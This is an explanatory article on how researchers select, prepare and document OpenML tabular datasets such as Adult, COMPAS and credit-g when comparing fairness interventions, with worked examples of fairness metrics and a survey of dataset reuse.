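# OpenML tabular datasets in comparisons of fairness interventions: selection, provenance and documentation

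## How a fairness intervention is tested on a table of data

Fairness interventions, also called bias-mitigation methods, change a classifier's data, training or predictions to reduce differences between groups of people. A classifier is a program that uses past examples to assign cases to classes; a bank might use one to predict which loan applicants will repay. To find out which interventions work, researchers run several of them on the same public tables of data about people, many of which they download from OpenML, an open online repository of machine-learning datasets. They usually then rank the methods. The ranking depends on the tables and on what the researchers did to them beforehand, as well as on the methods themselves.

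### The table

Each row of the table describes one person, and each column gives one fact about that person. One column is the target, which the classifier predicts, and most of the others are features, which it takes as inputs. The target normally has two values, and the favourable label is the one that counts as the good outcome for the person. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three tables that recur throughout this literature. In Adult, a set of US census records, the favourable label is an income above 50,000 dollars. In COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants in Florida, it is no new offence, and in Credit, a table of bank customers, it is no default.

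A sensitive attribute is a column, such as sex, race or age, that defines the groups between which researchers measure fairness. They mark one of these groups as privileged and use it as the reference group. A group's base rate is the share of its members that have the favourable label in the data. A scenario is one dataset combined with one choice of sensitive attribute or attributes, so a single table can appear in a comparison several times. Li and colleagues create six scenarios from three tables by pairing each table with two attributes separately: sex and race for Adult and COMPAS, and sex and age for Credit.

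Most comparisons allow only two labels and two groups. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) explain in *Where to Intervene?* that researchers have defined or tested most group fairness measures and most interventions only for that case, and that AI Fairness 360, the IBM toolkit that supplies many of the implementations, supports it for every intervention it contains. The race column in COMPAS, for example, has six categories, which must be reduced to two before most of the methods will run.

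### The steps of a comparison

The first step is to convert the table into a form a classifier can use, which generally means numbers with no missing values. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, rescale the numerical columns and replace each categorical column with a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each value it can take. This turns the 12 features of Adult into 101. Preprocessing here means any change to the table before training, so it also includes dropping rows and merging categories.

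The researchers then split the rows at random into a training set and a test set. *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022), for example, puts 70% of the rows into the training set and 30% into the test set. It first trains a baseline classifier on the original training rows, without any intervention. It then applies an intervention to the training rows, trains a new classifier on the result, and scores both classifiers on the untouched test rows. It repeats this process ten times with different random splits and compares the two sets of scores with a significance test. The baseline is needed to tell whether the intervention reduced the gap between groups or the gap was already small.

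Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, carried out the same procedure on a much larger scale with FairGround, their corpus of 44 tables. They ran seven interventions and a baseline on 136 scenarios, each with five random splits, and so trained 5,440 models. The baseline was logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. For every intervention and every measure they computed a delta score:

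delta = score with the intervention − score of the baseline

A positive delta is an improvement on a measure of accuracy, while a negative delta is an improvement on a measure of the gap between groups. The researchers can then rank the interventions within each scenario on each measure. A ranking does not show how large the differences are, so two methods ranked next to each other may differ by 0.2 or by 0.002.

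### Where an intervention can act

A fairness intervention can change the training data (pre-processing), the training procedure (in-processing) or the finished predictions (post-processing). Pre-processing interventions can be confused with ordinary preprocessing, which every table undergoes even when fairness is not a goal.

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) designed Disparate Impact Remover to change the features in the training data but not the labels. For each numerical column, it finds each person's rank within their own group and replaces their value with the one at the same rank in a common distribution lying between the groups. In their invented example, women average 550 on a school test and men average 400. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 hold the same rank in their groups, so both have 625 after the repair. A setting λ between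 0 and 1 controls how far the values move. In one version of the method, the new value is (1 − λ) times the old one plus λ times the fully repaired one. Because ranks require an order, Feldman and colleagues removed all unordered categorical columns from their tables before testing the method.

Adversarial Debiasing changes the training procedure. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train a predictor, which computes the target from the features, alongside an adversary, which computes the sensitive attribute from the predictor's output. Each training step adjusts the predictor to lower its own error and raise the adversary's. If the output does not help the adversary, it carries no usable information about the group. The method can target several definitions of fairness, depending on the adversary's inputs. Giving the adversary only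 the output pushes the predictor towards equal rates of favourable predictions across groups, while adding the true label pushes it towards equal error rates.

Group-specific thresholds leave the trained classifier unchanged. Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 and usually predict the favourable label for everyone above a single threshold. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, instead choose a separate threshold for each group. Two fixed thresholds, one per group, are enough to give both groups the same chance of a favourable prediction among people who truly have the favourable label. Also equalizing the error rates among people without that label may require randomization. A group then gets a lower and an upper threshold, and a weighted coin toss decides the cases in between. The method requires knowing the group of every new person.

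### The measures, with an example

Write Y for the true label and Ŷ for the predicted one, with 1 as the favourable value, and G for the group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) is then the share of group g that the classifier predicts to have the favourable label. Two measures use nothing else:

demographic parity difference = largest P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) − smallest P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g)

disparate impact = P(Ŷ = 1 | unprivileged group) ÷ P(Ŷ = 1 | reference group)

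Suppose a test set contains two groups of 100 people, and the classifier predicts the favourable label for 60 people in the reference group and 30 in the other. The demographic parity difference is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and the disparate impact is 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5. If both groups received the favourable prediction at the same rate, the difference would be 0 and the ratio would be 1.

The remaining measures depend on the true labels. The true positive rate of a group, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g), is the share of favourable predictions among members whose true label is favourable. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), is the share of favourable predictions among members whose true label is unfavourable. Suppose the true labels in the example are as follows.

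| | Reference group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| With the favourable label in the data | 50 | 25 |
| With a favourable prediction | 60 | 30 |
| Correct favourable predictions | 40 | 18 |
| Wrong favourable predictions | 20 | 12 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 18/25 = 0.72 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 0.40 | 12/75 = 0.16 |

equal opportunity difference = largest true positive rate − smallest true positive rate = 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08

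equalized odds difference = the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates = the larger of 0.08 and 0.24 = 0.24

This is the definition of equalized odds difference in Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for measuring fairness. Li and colleagues instead report an average odds difference, the mean of the two gaps, which here is 0.16. They use EOD to mean equal opportunity difference, while Simson and colleagues use it to mean equalized odds difference and give a formula that contains only the true positive rates. On the invented figures, that formula gives 0.08 and Fairlearn's gives 0.24. Anyone comparing numbers across papers therefore has to check the formula as well as the name.

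Fairness scores alone would reward useless classifiers. Hardt and colleagues point out that a classifier which gives everyone the same prediction satisfies equalized odds perfectly, and so researchers measure predictive performance next to fairness. Plain accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor guide when one label is much commoner than the other. About a quarter of the people in Adult, as Han and colleagues prepare it, have the favourable label, so a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is right about 75% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is only 0.5:

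balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) ÷ 2

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The true negative rate is 1 minus the false positive rate. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and precision is the share of favourable predictions that are correct. The researcher pools the groups to compute balanced accuracy and F1. In the example, 58 of the 75 people with the favourable label receive a favourable prediction, and 93 of the other 125 receive an unfavourable one. Balanced accuracy is therefore (0.773 + 0.744) ÷ 2, or about 0.76. Precision is 58/90, or 0.644, and F1 is about 0.70. Li and colleagues compute F1 once for each label and take the mean, which would give about 0.75 for the same predictions.

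Several of these figures depend on how the table is labelled. Swapping the two groups changes the disparate impact from 0.5 to 2. Swapping the favourable and unfavourable labels raises the equal opportunity difference from 0.08 to 0.24 and F1 from 0.70 to 0.79, even though the predictions stay the same. Neither swap changes the demographic parity difference, the equalized odds difference or balanced accuracy.

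Researchers also disagree about which kind of measure to trust. A perfect classifier in the example would give favourable predictions to exactly the 50 and the 25 people who have the favourable label. Its equalized odds difference would be 0, but its disparate impact would be 0.5, no better than that of the flawed classifier. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity in general because it rules out perfect prediction where base rates differ. They add that it allows a decision maker to select carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. The objection holds only if the target column is sound. *Common fairness metrics*, in Fairlearn's user guide, notes that historically biased labels may be worth little, in which case agreement with them is no sign of fairness and demographic parity may be the better choice. The choice of measure therefore depends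 on the quality of the labels, which cannot be judged from the scores.

A further complication with disparate impact is that papers often treat any ratio above 0.8 as fair. Feldman and colleagues took this threshold from a guideline of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. According to Fairlearn's guide, the threshold is only a first indication of discrimination in US federal employment cases and is not valid elsewhere. This seems right for most of the tables in question, which have nothing to do with hiring.

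Scores are estimated on a test set, and the estimates are rougher for small tables. Han and colleagues ran a baseline ten times with different splits and training seeds. In German Credit, which has 1,000 rows, the equalized odds gap between age groups averaged about 18%, with a standard deviation of nearly 11 points, so a single split could make almost any intervention look good or bad. In Adult, which has 45,222 rows, the gap between racial groups averaged 13%, with a standard deviation under 3 points.

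### What someone must decide first

To test a fairness intervention, a researcher first has to choose a table and then a variant of it, since one name often covers several files. The original source of Bank Marketing, a table of telephone sales calls by a Portuguese bank, offers four variants. The researcher then chooses the sensitive attribute. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) found in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* that users of Bank Marketing had variously picked age, job and marital status.

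Researchers must also choose the reference group, which requires a cut-off if the column is numerical, such as age. Feldman and colleagues divided the people in German Credit at age 25 because they wanted the worst case, and earlier work had found the greatest potential for discrimination at that cut-off. The target may need a cut-off too. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used the Utah records from ACSIncome, a newer census table modelled on Adult, and set the cut-off at the state's median income, about 38,000 dollars, whereas Adult uses 50,000.

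Preprocessing comes last and involves deciding which rows and features to keep, what to do about missing values, and which categories to merge. Even the number of people in Adult varies between comparisons. It is 48,842 in Li and colleagues, 47,621 in Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 45,222 in Han and colleagues, and 32,560 in FairGround.

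## What OpenML stores and why fairness researchers use it

OpenML is a free, non-commercial platform that stores datasets and the results of machine-learning experiments. Academics built it, mostly as volunteers, and Eindhoven University of Technology provides the servers. In *OpenML*, Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2025) look back on the platform's first ten years. They help to run it, so this is an insider's account, though a fairly frank one. The platform's main aim was to let researchers repeat and build on each other's experiments, so its records contain a great deal about prediction and very little about groups of people.

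### One dataset through the system

OpenML divides an experiment into datasets, tasks, flows, runs and collections. To illustrate these, we can use the dataset *credit-g*, OpenML's copy of German Credit, which classes 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks.

An OpenML dataset is a table with metadata, or information about the table. For example, *credit-g* (Hofmann, 2014) has the identifier 31. Jan van Rijn, one of OpenML's developers, uploaded it in April 2014, and the entry lists Hans Hofmann as its creator. Its metadata includes a version number, a file format, a licence and a default target, a column with the values "good" and "bad". A free-text description briefly explains each column and links to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the older archive that the table came from. The description also gives a weight to each kind of mistake, with five times as much weight on classing a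 bad customer as good as on the reverse.

OpenML's server analyses every table by itself. For credit-g it has computed about 100 statistics, from the number of missing values (none) to the error rates of some simple classifiers. For each categorical column it also counts how often each value occurs with each label. One of these columns, personal_status, combines sex with marital status:

| Value of personal_status | Good | Bad | Share good |
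|---|---|---|---|
| Male, single | 402 | 146 | 73.4% |
| Male, married or widowed | 67 | 25 | 72.8% |
| Male, divorced or separated | 30 | 20 | 60.0% |
| Female, divorced, dependent or married | 201 | 109 | 64.8% |

The male rows add up to 690 men, of whom 72.3% have the label "good", compared with 64.8% of the 310 women. Researchers can therefore get the base rates by sex without downloading the table, although nothing in the entry marks the column as sensitive. For a numerical column such as age, the server stores only summary figures like the mean and the range, so researchers have to calculate base rates by age group from the data itself.

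A task sets out what to predict and how to test the predictions. According to OpenML's database documentation, a classification task must name a dataset, a target and a procedure for splitting the rows. It may also name an evaluation measure, a table of costs or a special test set. Task 31, the example in OpenML's *Tasks*, uses the dataset credit-g and ten fixed splits for cross-validation. The rows are divided into ten folds, and each split uses a different fold as the test set and the other nine for training. Credit-g is also dataset 31, but the matching numbers are a coincidence. Task 59, for example, uses dataset 61. One dataset can have many tasks, and their targets can differ.

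A flow describes an algorithm, and a run applies a flow to a task with particular settings. In OpenML's *Run 10435960* (2020), Bilge Celik applied a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to task 31. The record lists the settings, including the number of trees (100) and the random seed. OpenML users always train models on their own computers, then upload the predictions for the server to score. Celik's run classified about 76.4% of the people correctly, compared with about 70% if everyone were labelled a good risk. Credit-g has more than 500,000 runs.

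The scores in OpenML's run listings include accuracy, precision, recall and several measures of error, but none that compares groups. A researcher can add that comparison afterwards, because OpenML's *Metadata definition* requires a row number with every prediction for a classification task. With the row numbers, they could look up each person's sex in the table and compute, say, the equalized odds difference of a run from years ago. Bischl and colleagues mention a project that reused stored predictions to test ways of combining classifiers with a fraction of the usual computation, and fairness studies should be able to reuse them too.

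The last object is the collection. A collection of runs is a study, and a collection of tasks is a benchmarking suite. Credit-g belongs to the best-known suite, OpenML-CC18.

### Uploading and changing an entry

Anyone can download datasets from OpenML without an account and upload them after opening one. According to OpenML's guide *Creating and sharing datasets*, an upload must have a name, a description and a licence. The creator, collection date, citation, link to the original data and default target are optional. The description can be very short. The one in the guide's first code example is "A dataset from me for you..." The database also has a field for the dataset from which a table was derived, but uploaders rarely use it, according to the documentation.

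OpenML's *Data* explains that a new entry is "in preparation" until it passes an automatic check, and then becomes "active". An entry later found to have a severe problem can be "deactivated", though people can still download it. An active status doesn't mean an expert has looked at the contents. Bischl and colleagues acknowledge that open platforms typically have no formal review before publication. They warn that descriptions may omit crucial information about the variables or the origin of the data, and that tasks may have the wrong target. OpenML's terms make uploaders solely responsible for what they submit.

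OpenML's version numbers don't reliably show which tables are related. When someone uploads a table under an existing name, OpenML gives it the next version number, whether or not the two tables are related. OpenML acknowledges in its older documentation that calling them versions of the same dataset is "not necessarily true". Related tables can also have different names. *German-Credit-Risk* (2022) is another copy of the German credit data, but no version number connects it to credit-g because the names differ. It also lacks a creator and a default target. If a paper gives only a dataset's name, readers may not be able to tell which table the researchers used, whereas the OpenML identifier identifies the table.

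Users can edit an entry's descriptive fields, such as the description, creator and collection date, and OpenML keeps the earlier versions. Only the owner can change the default target and the list of columns to ignore, and only while the dataset has no tasks. To correct the data itself, someone has to upload a new table or "fork" the old one (make a copy that they own). These rules protect old results, since nobody can alter the data behind them, but a faulty table can stay in use long after a better one has appeared.

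OpenML has no separate field for a table's preprocessing history, so that history appears in the description, if anywhere. An earlier description of credit-g, still available on a test server as OpenML's *credit-g* (2014), included a note that someone had replaced the codes 1 and 2 in the target column with "good" and "bad". The current description omits this note. Its loss does little harm, but a note about dropped rows or merged categories could be lost in the same way.

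### Why researchers use it

OpenML's most obvious attraction is convenience. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, the command `fetch_openml(data_id=31)` downloads credit-g and loads it as a table. Changing the number loads a different dataset, because OpenML converts its datasets to a uniform format. Researchers can therefore easily add another dataset to a comparison without writing a new loading program.

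Fairness libraries also include functions that load datasets. Fairlearn has them for Adult, Bank Marketing and Boston Housing, a table of house prices. An older version of its documentation lists OpenML as the source of Boston Housing and UCI as the source of the other two. The Boston Housing function also displays a warning about the table's fairness problems, notably a column derived from the share of Black residents in each town. *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* (Hirzel and Feffer, 2023) describes loading functions for 20 tables, 15 of them from OpenML, written for IBM's open-source library Lale.

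Loading a table from OpenML can take one line of code, but the table is still not ready for a fairness comparison. In an example from auto-sklearn, a tool that selects and tunes classifiers automatically, the line that loads credit-g is followed by one that recodes "bad" as 1 and "good" as 0, so that 1 stands for the rarer label. Fairness software often takes 1 as the favourable label, so anyone who copied these lines into such a program would be treating bad credit as the favourable outcome when comparing groups.

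Fixed splits are a more scientific reason to use OpenML. Two researchers who both use task 31 train and test on the same rows, so a lucky split can't explain why one method beats the other. This matters most for small tables such as German Credit. But OpenML's stratified splits only keep every label present in every fold, and don't do the same for sex or nationality. In credit-g, 37 people are not foreign workers, and only four of them have the label "bad". With ten folds, at least six contain none of those four, so the group's false positive rate is undefined in those folds. A researcher who wants an equalized odds difference for this column has to pool the folds or make new splits.

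Every entry also states a licence, which shows whether researchers may reuse the data. OpenML's *Terms & Citation* lists two Creative Commons options for datasets, one of which requires attribution. The licence listed for credit-g is instead "Public", the database's default value. UCI's page for the same data, *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (Hofmann, 1994), gives a Creative Commons licence, so the original source is worth checking.

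Stable identifiers don't guarantee that an old experiment will still run. Bischl and colleagues report that OpenML kept its interfaces fully compatible with old software for a while, but this became too much work for a volunteer project. They advise researchers who want a lasting record to store the data together with their code.

### OpenML-CC18 and the choice of datasets

Researchers who choose their own datasets can pick those on which a new method does well. Benchmarking suites are meant to make this harder by fixing the list in advance. One such suite, OpenML-CC18, contains 72 tasks on 72 datasets, according to OpenML's *Benchmark suites*. Its makers selected them by published rules from everything on the site in mid-2018.

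OpenML's *Benchmarking* gives the rules for including a dataset and the reasons for them. A dataset must have between 500 and 100,000 rows, which leaves enough for a test set without making training too slow. It may have at most 5,000 features. The least common label must appear more than 0.05 times as often as the most common one, which rules out very unbalanced datasets. The rules also exclude artificial data, datasets with no source or reference, and those that a very simple classifier can solve perfectly. Subsets of larger datasets and targets made by splitting a numerical column in two are excluded as well, because there is no objective way to choose the subset or the cut-off.

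None of these rules concerns people or sensitive attributes, and some of them would exclude tables that fairness researchers use. Four of the 20 tables in Hirzel and Feffer's collection have fewer than 500 rows. The Utah records from ACSIncome, which Angelozzi and Arcolezi used, would break two of the rules, because they are a subset of a larger dataset and their label is a numerical income split at a threshold. OpenML-CC18 is a reasonable test of how well classifiers predict, but it can't serve as a ready-made list for comparing fairness interventions.

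### How widely researchers use it

Bischl and colleagues collected 1,789 papers that cite OpenML's main publications and analysed 1,528 of them, after leaving out papers from 2025 and those they couldn't read. They sorted the papers by what the researchers had used:

| Use of OpenML | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,127 | 73.8% |
| Benchmarking suites | 194 | 12.7% |
| Other people's experimental results | 66 | 4.3% |
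| Uploading datasets | 23 | 1.5% |
| Citation only | 319 | 20.9% |

These figures cover all of machine learning, and the review has no separate count for fairness. They probably understate dataset use, because someone who loads a table through another library may never cite OpenML. For every paper that used a suite, nearly six used datasets, so most researchers apparently still choose their own tables, and only a minority have the protection against cherry-picking that a suite offers. Very few researchers upload datasets to OpenML, and about 70% of the 23 papers whose authors did so had a core member of the OpenML team as a co-author.

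By 2026 OpenML had more than 25,000 datasets and 15 million runs. Fairness researchers have less choice than the number of datasets suggests, because more than 17,000 of them came from a single batch of drug-discovery data uploaded in 2016.

Many of the other entries are copies of datasets that OpenML's developers imported in 2014 and 2015 from older repositories, of which UCI was the best known. UCI now has its own one-line loading function, and its German Credit page has a permanent identifier that papers can cite. It does not have OpenML's tasks, fixed splits or stored results. Kaggle, a commercial site known for its prediction competitions, hosts results as well as data, but its users can share data in any form, so a program that loads one table may not work on the next.

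### What the format lacks for fairness work

Hirzel and Feffer point out that OpenML neither identifies the datasets that are relevant to fairness nor supplies the information needed to use them. For credit-g, they had to add the following themselves:

- the favourable label, which is "good"
- the first sensitive attribute, personal_status, with the three male categories as the reference group
- the second sensitive attribute, age, with everyone aged 26 or over as the reference group

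A person could guess which label is favourable by reading the description, but a program processing dozens of tables can't. No default is safe either, because in Hirzel and Feffer's metadata the favourable label is 1 for Bank Marketing and 0 for a table of credit-card defaults.

According to its database documentation, OpenML records whether each column is the default target, a row identifier or a column to ignore, but it has no field for a sensitive attribute, a reference group or a favourable label. Around 2025 the developers added a place for users to describe individual columns, which could hold some of this information, but it was still empty in April 2026. Users can also tag a dataset with any word, but none of the tags on credit-g, which include "credit_scoring" and "finance_problem", refers to fairness.

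Bischl and colleagues write that a task can name sensitive columns "to be masked out", or hidden from the classifier. The database documentation doesn't list this among the inputs of a classification task, although a dataset's list of columns to ignore has much the same effect. Neither method defines groups. Measuring fairness requires knowing which group each person in the test set belongs to, and interventions such as Disparate Impact Remover also need this information during training. In credit-g, masking personal_status would also hide marital status, which a researcher might want to keep as a feature.

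OpenML had no official fairness suite as of mid-2026. Its documentation describes only OpenML-CC18 and its predecessor, OpenML100, which OpenML no longer recommends. Users can create their own suites, but a suite is a list of tasks, so a fairness suite could store the reference groups only in its free-text description.

New fields would not settle which groups to compare. Hirzel and Feffer argue that the relevant columns and labels are open to interpretation and that researchers should work them out with the people affected. They chose a format that is easy to change. A single official reference group for each table could make one debatable choice look like a fact about the data. Recording the choices different researchers made would avoid this and let readers see whether two papers on credit-g had compared the same groups.

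## How researchers choose datasets for a comparison

OpenML doesn't mark which tables suit fairness work, so researchers have to find them by other means. They may reuse the tables from earlier papers, use those that come with a software toolkit, pick from a published survey, or search a repository for data about people. The first three methods tend to yield the same few tables.

### Four ways of finding a table

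Researchers often justify their choice of datasets by precedent. Li and colleagues describe Adult, COMPAS and Credit as well-established benchmarks and cite earlier papers that used them. *FairRF* (2026), which presents a search method for balancing several goals at once, uses Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and MEPS, a US survey of medical care, because they are "widely adopted in the fairness literature". Some researchers reuse a whole experimental design. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reuses 44 tasks from previous work, drawn from only five tables. The tables yield eight scenarios with one sensitive attribute and three with two, and combining each of these 11 scenarios with four types of classifier gives the 44 tasks.

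Using the same datasets as earlier papers lets readers compare new results with old ones. For this reason, *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, recommends using at least Adult and COMPAS, although it also reports criticism of both. Such comparisons are less useful than they seem because researchers prepare the datasets differently, and even the number of rows in Adult varies between papers.

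A toolkit makes some datasets easier to load, and so easier to choose. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) uses five datasets through AI Fairness 360, two of which are the 2015 and 2016 editions of the same survey, MEPS. It states that the datasets need no additional preprocessing or cleaning. However, Adult has missing values, which some program has to drop or fill. If the toolkit's loader does this, the researcher may never notice that there was a choice between dropping and filling them.

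Surveys of datasets could widen the selection, but researchers can also use them to justify choosing familiar datasets. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (Simões and Correia, 2026) studies automated machine learning (AutoML), in which a program chooses the preprocessing, the classifier and its settings. It compares a program that optimizes only predictive performance with one that also optimizes fairness. It uses Adult, Bank Marketing and a table of credit card defaults, citing the list of 15 datasets in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021).

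Three datasets is a normal number for this kind of work. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) lists eight earlier papers on fairness in AutoML, each using one to four datasets. Six of the eight used Adult, and two of those six used no other dataset. The choice of dataset can affect the results a good deal. In Simões and Correia's experiment, adding fairness to the objective reduced the demographic parity difference by about 30% on the credit card table and 29% on Bank Marketing, but by only 4% on Adult.

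In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) looked for an openly available table about Europeans, no more than 25 years old, with an outcome that is good or bad for the person. They used a search engine that covers over 200 fairness datasets and found 22 tables with a suitable outcome, including 14 from the United States and three from Europe. One of the European tables was too old and another, the Dutch census, required approval. This left only Student Performance, which describes pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools.

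Student Performance then turned out to be a weak test of fairness interventions. On two of the three group measures that Legast and colleagues used, a classifier trained without any intervention already gave almost equal results for girls and boys. There was a clear gap between pupils aged 18 or over and younger ones, but older pupils are usually older because they have failed before, and past failure is a reasonable predictor of exam results. Legast and colleagues therefore doubt that age should count as a sensitive attribute in this dataset.

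Searching OpenML itself would be cruder, because only column names and free text show whether a table has a sensitive attribute. A search for columns named "sex" would miss *credit-g*, where sex is part of personal_status, and would return less relevant tables such as the *Titanic* passenger list.

### How often the same tables appear

In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) searched article titles from seven major conferences and a series of workshops, from 2014 to June 2021, for words such as "fair", "bias" and "disparate". They kept 558 articles on fairness, which used 226 datasets, including collections of images and text. More than 100 of the datasets appeared in a single article, and only nine appeared in ten or more.

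The 2022 survey of fairness interventions covers 324 publications with experiments. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) covers 95 software-engineering studies, found through a search updated in September 2025.

| Dataset | Fabris and colleagues: articles | *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*: publications | Nepomuceno and Petrillo: studies |
|---|---|---|---|
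| Adult | 118 | 249 (77%) | 48 (51%) |
| COMPAS | 81 | 166 (51%) | 30 (32%) |
| German Credit | 35 | 97 (30%) | 37 (39%) |
| Communities and Crime | 26 | 42 (13%) | not listed |
| Bank Marketing | 19 | 38 (12%) | 27 (28%) |
| Law School | 17 | 33 (10%) | not listed |
| Credit card default | 11 | 24 (7%) | 18 (19%) |
| MEPS | under 10 | 14 (4%) | 17 (18%) |

Adult ranks first in every column of the table. It also ranks first in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), which counts interventions instead of papers and finds 32 tested on Adult, 15 on German Credit and nine on COMPAS. Adult's lower percentage in the last column isn't evidence of a decline, because Nepomuceno and Petrillo cover a different field, and 27 of their 95 studies offer knowledge rather than software, so some may not use a dataset at all. Their studies also go back to about 2017,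 so the count combines older and newer practice.

Individual papers show more about current practice, though those discussed here are not a representative sample. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) uses Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS. All the papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed so far in this section use Adult, except those that only count or survey other work. But some researchers have begun to use other datasets as well. Angelozzi and Arcolezi include ACSIncome and a synthetic data generator. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) keeps COMPAS and MEPS, replaces Adult with newer census data, and adds Student Performance and data on law students and two kinds of loans. It loads the data for three of its eight evaluations through FairGround.

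Papers have also used few datasets. In the 2022 survey, papers most often used two datasets, and the average was 2.7. Nine in ten papers used four or fewer, and the most any paper used was 11.

Fabris and colleagues suggest that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit became standard because early and influential work used them. Other researchers then had an incentive to test new methods on the same datasets, which made them more standard still. The three have some merit as benchmarks because they come from real human processes, contain sensitive attributes and have base rates that differ between groups. Using them also shows that a researcher didn't invent data to suit a method. But Fabris and colleagues question their use as general-purpose benchmarks, citing contrived tasks, noise, coding mistakes and age. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which proposes a standard information sheet for fairness interventions,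 repeats the warning.

### What toolkits and surveys contain

Hirzel and Feffer count eight datasets in AI Fairness 360. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* names five: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and MEPS. Part of the difference is that the toolkit has separate loaders for three MEPS files. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) used the same five to compare 17 interventions, and presented five as a good number because 90% of fairness papers had used no more than three.

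Fairlearn includes loaders for Adult and Bank Marketing. Simson and colleagues say that toolkits contain "only a few illustrative datasets", which seems fair. A few examples are enough to teach someone how a function works, but they are a poor basis for deciding which intervention works best, because nobody chose them to represent the range of tables an intervention might be applied to.

Le Quy and colleagues used a clearer rule, including a dataset if at least three fairness-related papers had used it and it was publicly available in a known repository such as UCI or Kaggle. Of their 15 datasets, six concern finance, four education, three crime, one health care and one employment. Two are versions of COMPAS and two are the mathematics and Portuguese halves of Student Performance. Eight of the 15 come from the United States.

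The rule keeps out obscure tables, but a new and better table can't qualify until several papers have used it. The rule also didn't guarantee easy access. Hirzel and Feffer found some of the 15 tables difficult to obtain, and the 15 include the Dutch census, which Legast and colleagues rejected because it was hard to access.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares ten fairness interventions on six tables, none of which is among the three standard ones. Five come from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, and have between 620,937 and 3,236,107 rows, so random variation between splits should be a much smaller problem than in German Credit. The sixth, SchoolPerformance, has only 856 rows, but its labels include both people's guesses about how pupils would do at school and the pupils' actual results. Defrance and colleagues train classifiers on the guesses, which they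 assume to be more biased, and test them on the results. This lets them check whether an intervention reduces accuracy or only reduces agreement with biased labels.

This selection is well reasoned but narrow. Five of the six tables come from the same survey and country, so an intervention that suits this survey could do well on all five. Defrance and colleagues add that tables with two sets of labels are rare and often small.

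### The Hirzel and Feffer suite

Hirzel and Feffer assembled a suite of 20 tables to make larger comparisons easier. The tables have from 118 to 48,842 rows and from 5 to 1,936 feature columns. Fifteen come from OpenML, two come from the news organization ProPublica, which published COMPAS, and three come from the US health agency that publishes MEPS.

"A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification" describes its selection of tables as one that grew over time. The tables were chosen because they were easy to download and had reasonable terms of use, and most had already appeared in fairness research. These criteria concern convenience and precedent, and they don't mention the decision that a classifier would support. The loading functions fetch only the 15 OpenML tables automatically, and they print instructions for downloading the other five by hand.

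Each function returns the features, the target and fairness metadata. Like the metadata for *credit-g*, this lists the favourable labels and the sensitive attributes, with the values or numerical ranges that make up each reference group. Where possible, Hirzel and Feffer copied the choices of earlier papers. The functions change little in the data beyond turning numerical targets into categories and removing columns that would reveal the target.

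The following selection shows the range. Hirzel and Feffer don't state what decision each table represents, so the last column gives a plausible use.

| Name | Rows | Favourable outcome | First sensitive attribute | Decision a prediction could inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ricci | 118 | Promotion | Race | Whom to promote |
| creditg | 1,000 | Good credit risk | Sex and marital status | Whom to lend to |
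| titanic | 1,309 | Survival | Sex | None |
| us_crime | 1,994 | Less violent crime | Whether over 6% of residents are Black | Where to send police or money |
| compas | 6,172 | No new offence within two years | Sex | Whom to release |
| speeddating | 8,378 | A match | Whether the pair have the same race | Whom to introduce |
| nursery | 12,960 | Special priority | Parents' occupation | Which children to admit |
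| law_school | 20,800 | Undergraduate grade average above 3 | Race | Unclear |
| bank | 45,211 | Subscribing to a deposit | Age | Whom to telephone |
| adult | 48,842 | Income above 50,000 dollars | Race | Unclear |

Eight of the 20 tables have a second sensitive attribute, which makes 28 scenarios if each attribute counts separately. The tables come from 16 independent sources, because three are from MEPS, two from COMPAS and two from Student Performance.

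Eleven of the tables also appear in Le Quy and colleagues' list. The other nine are the three MEPS files, heart disease, teaching evaluations, a US survey of young people, the *Titanic*, speed dating and nursery schools. Most of the entries that look odd in a fairness comparison are among these nine.

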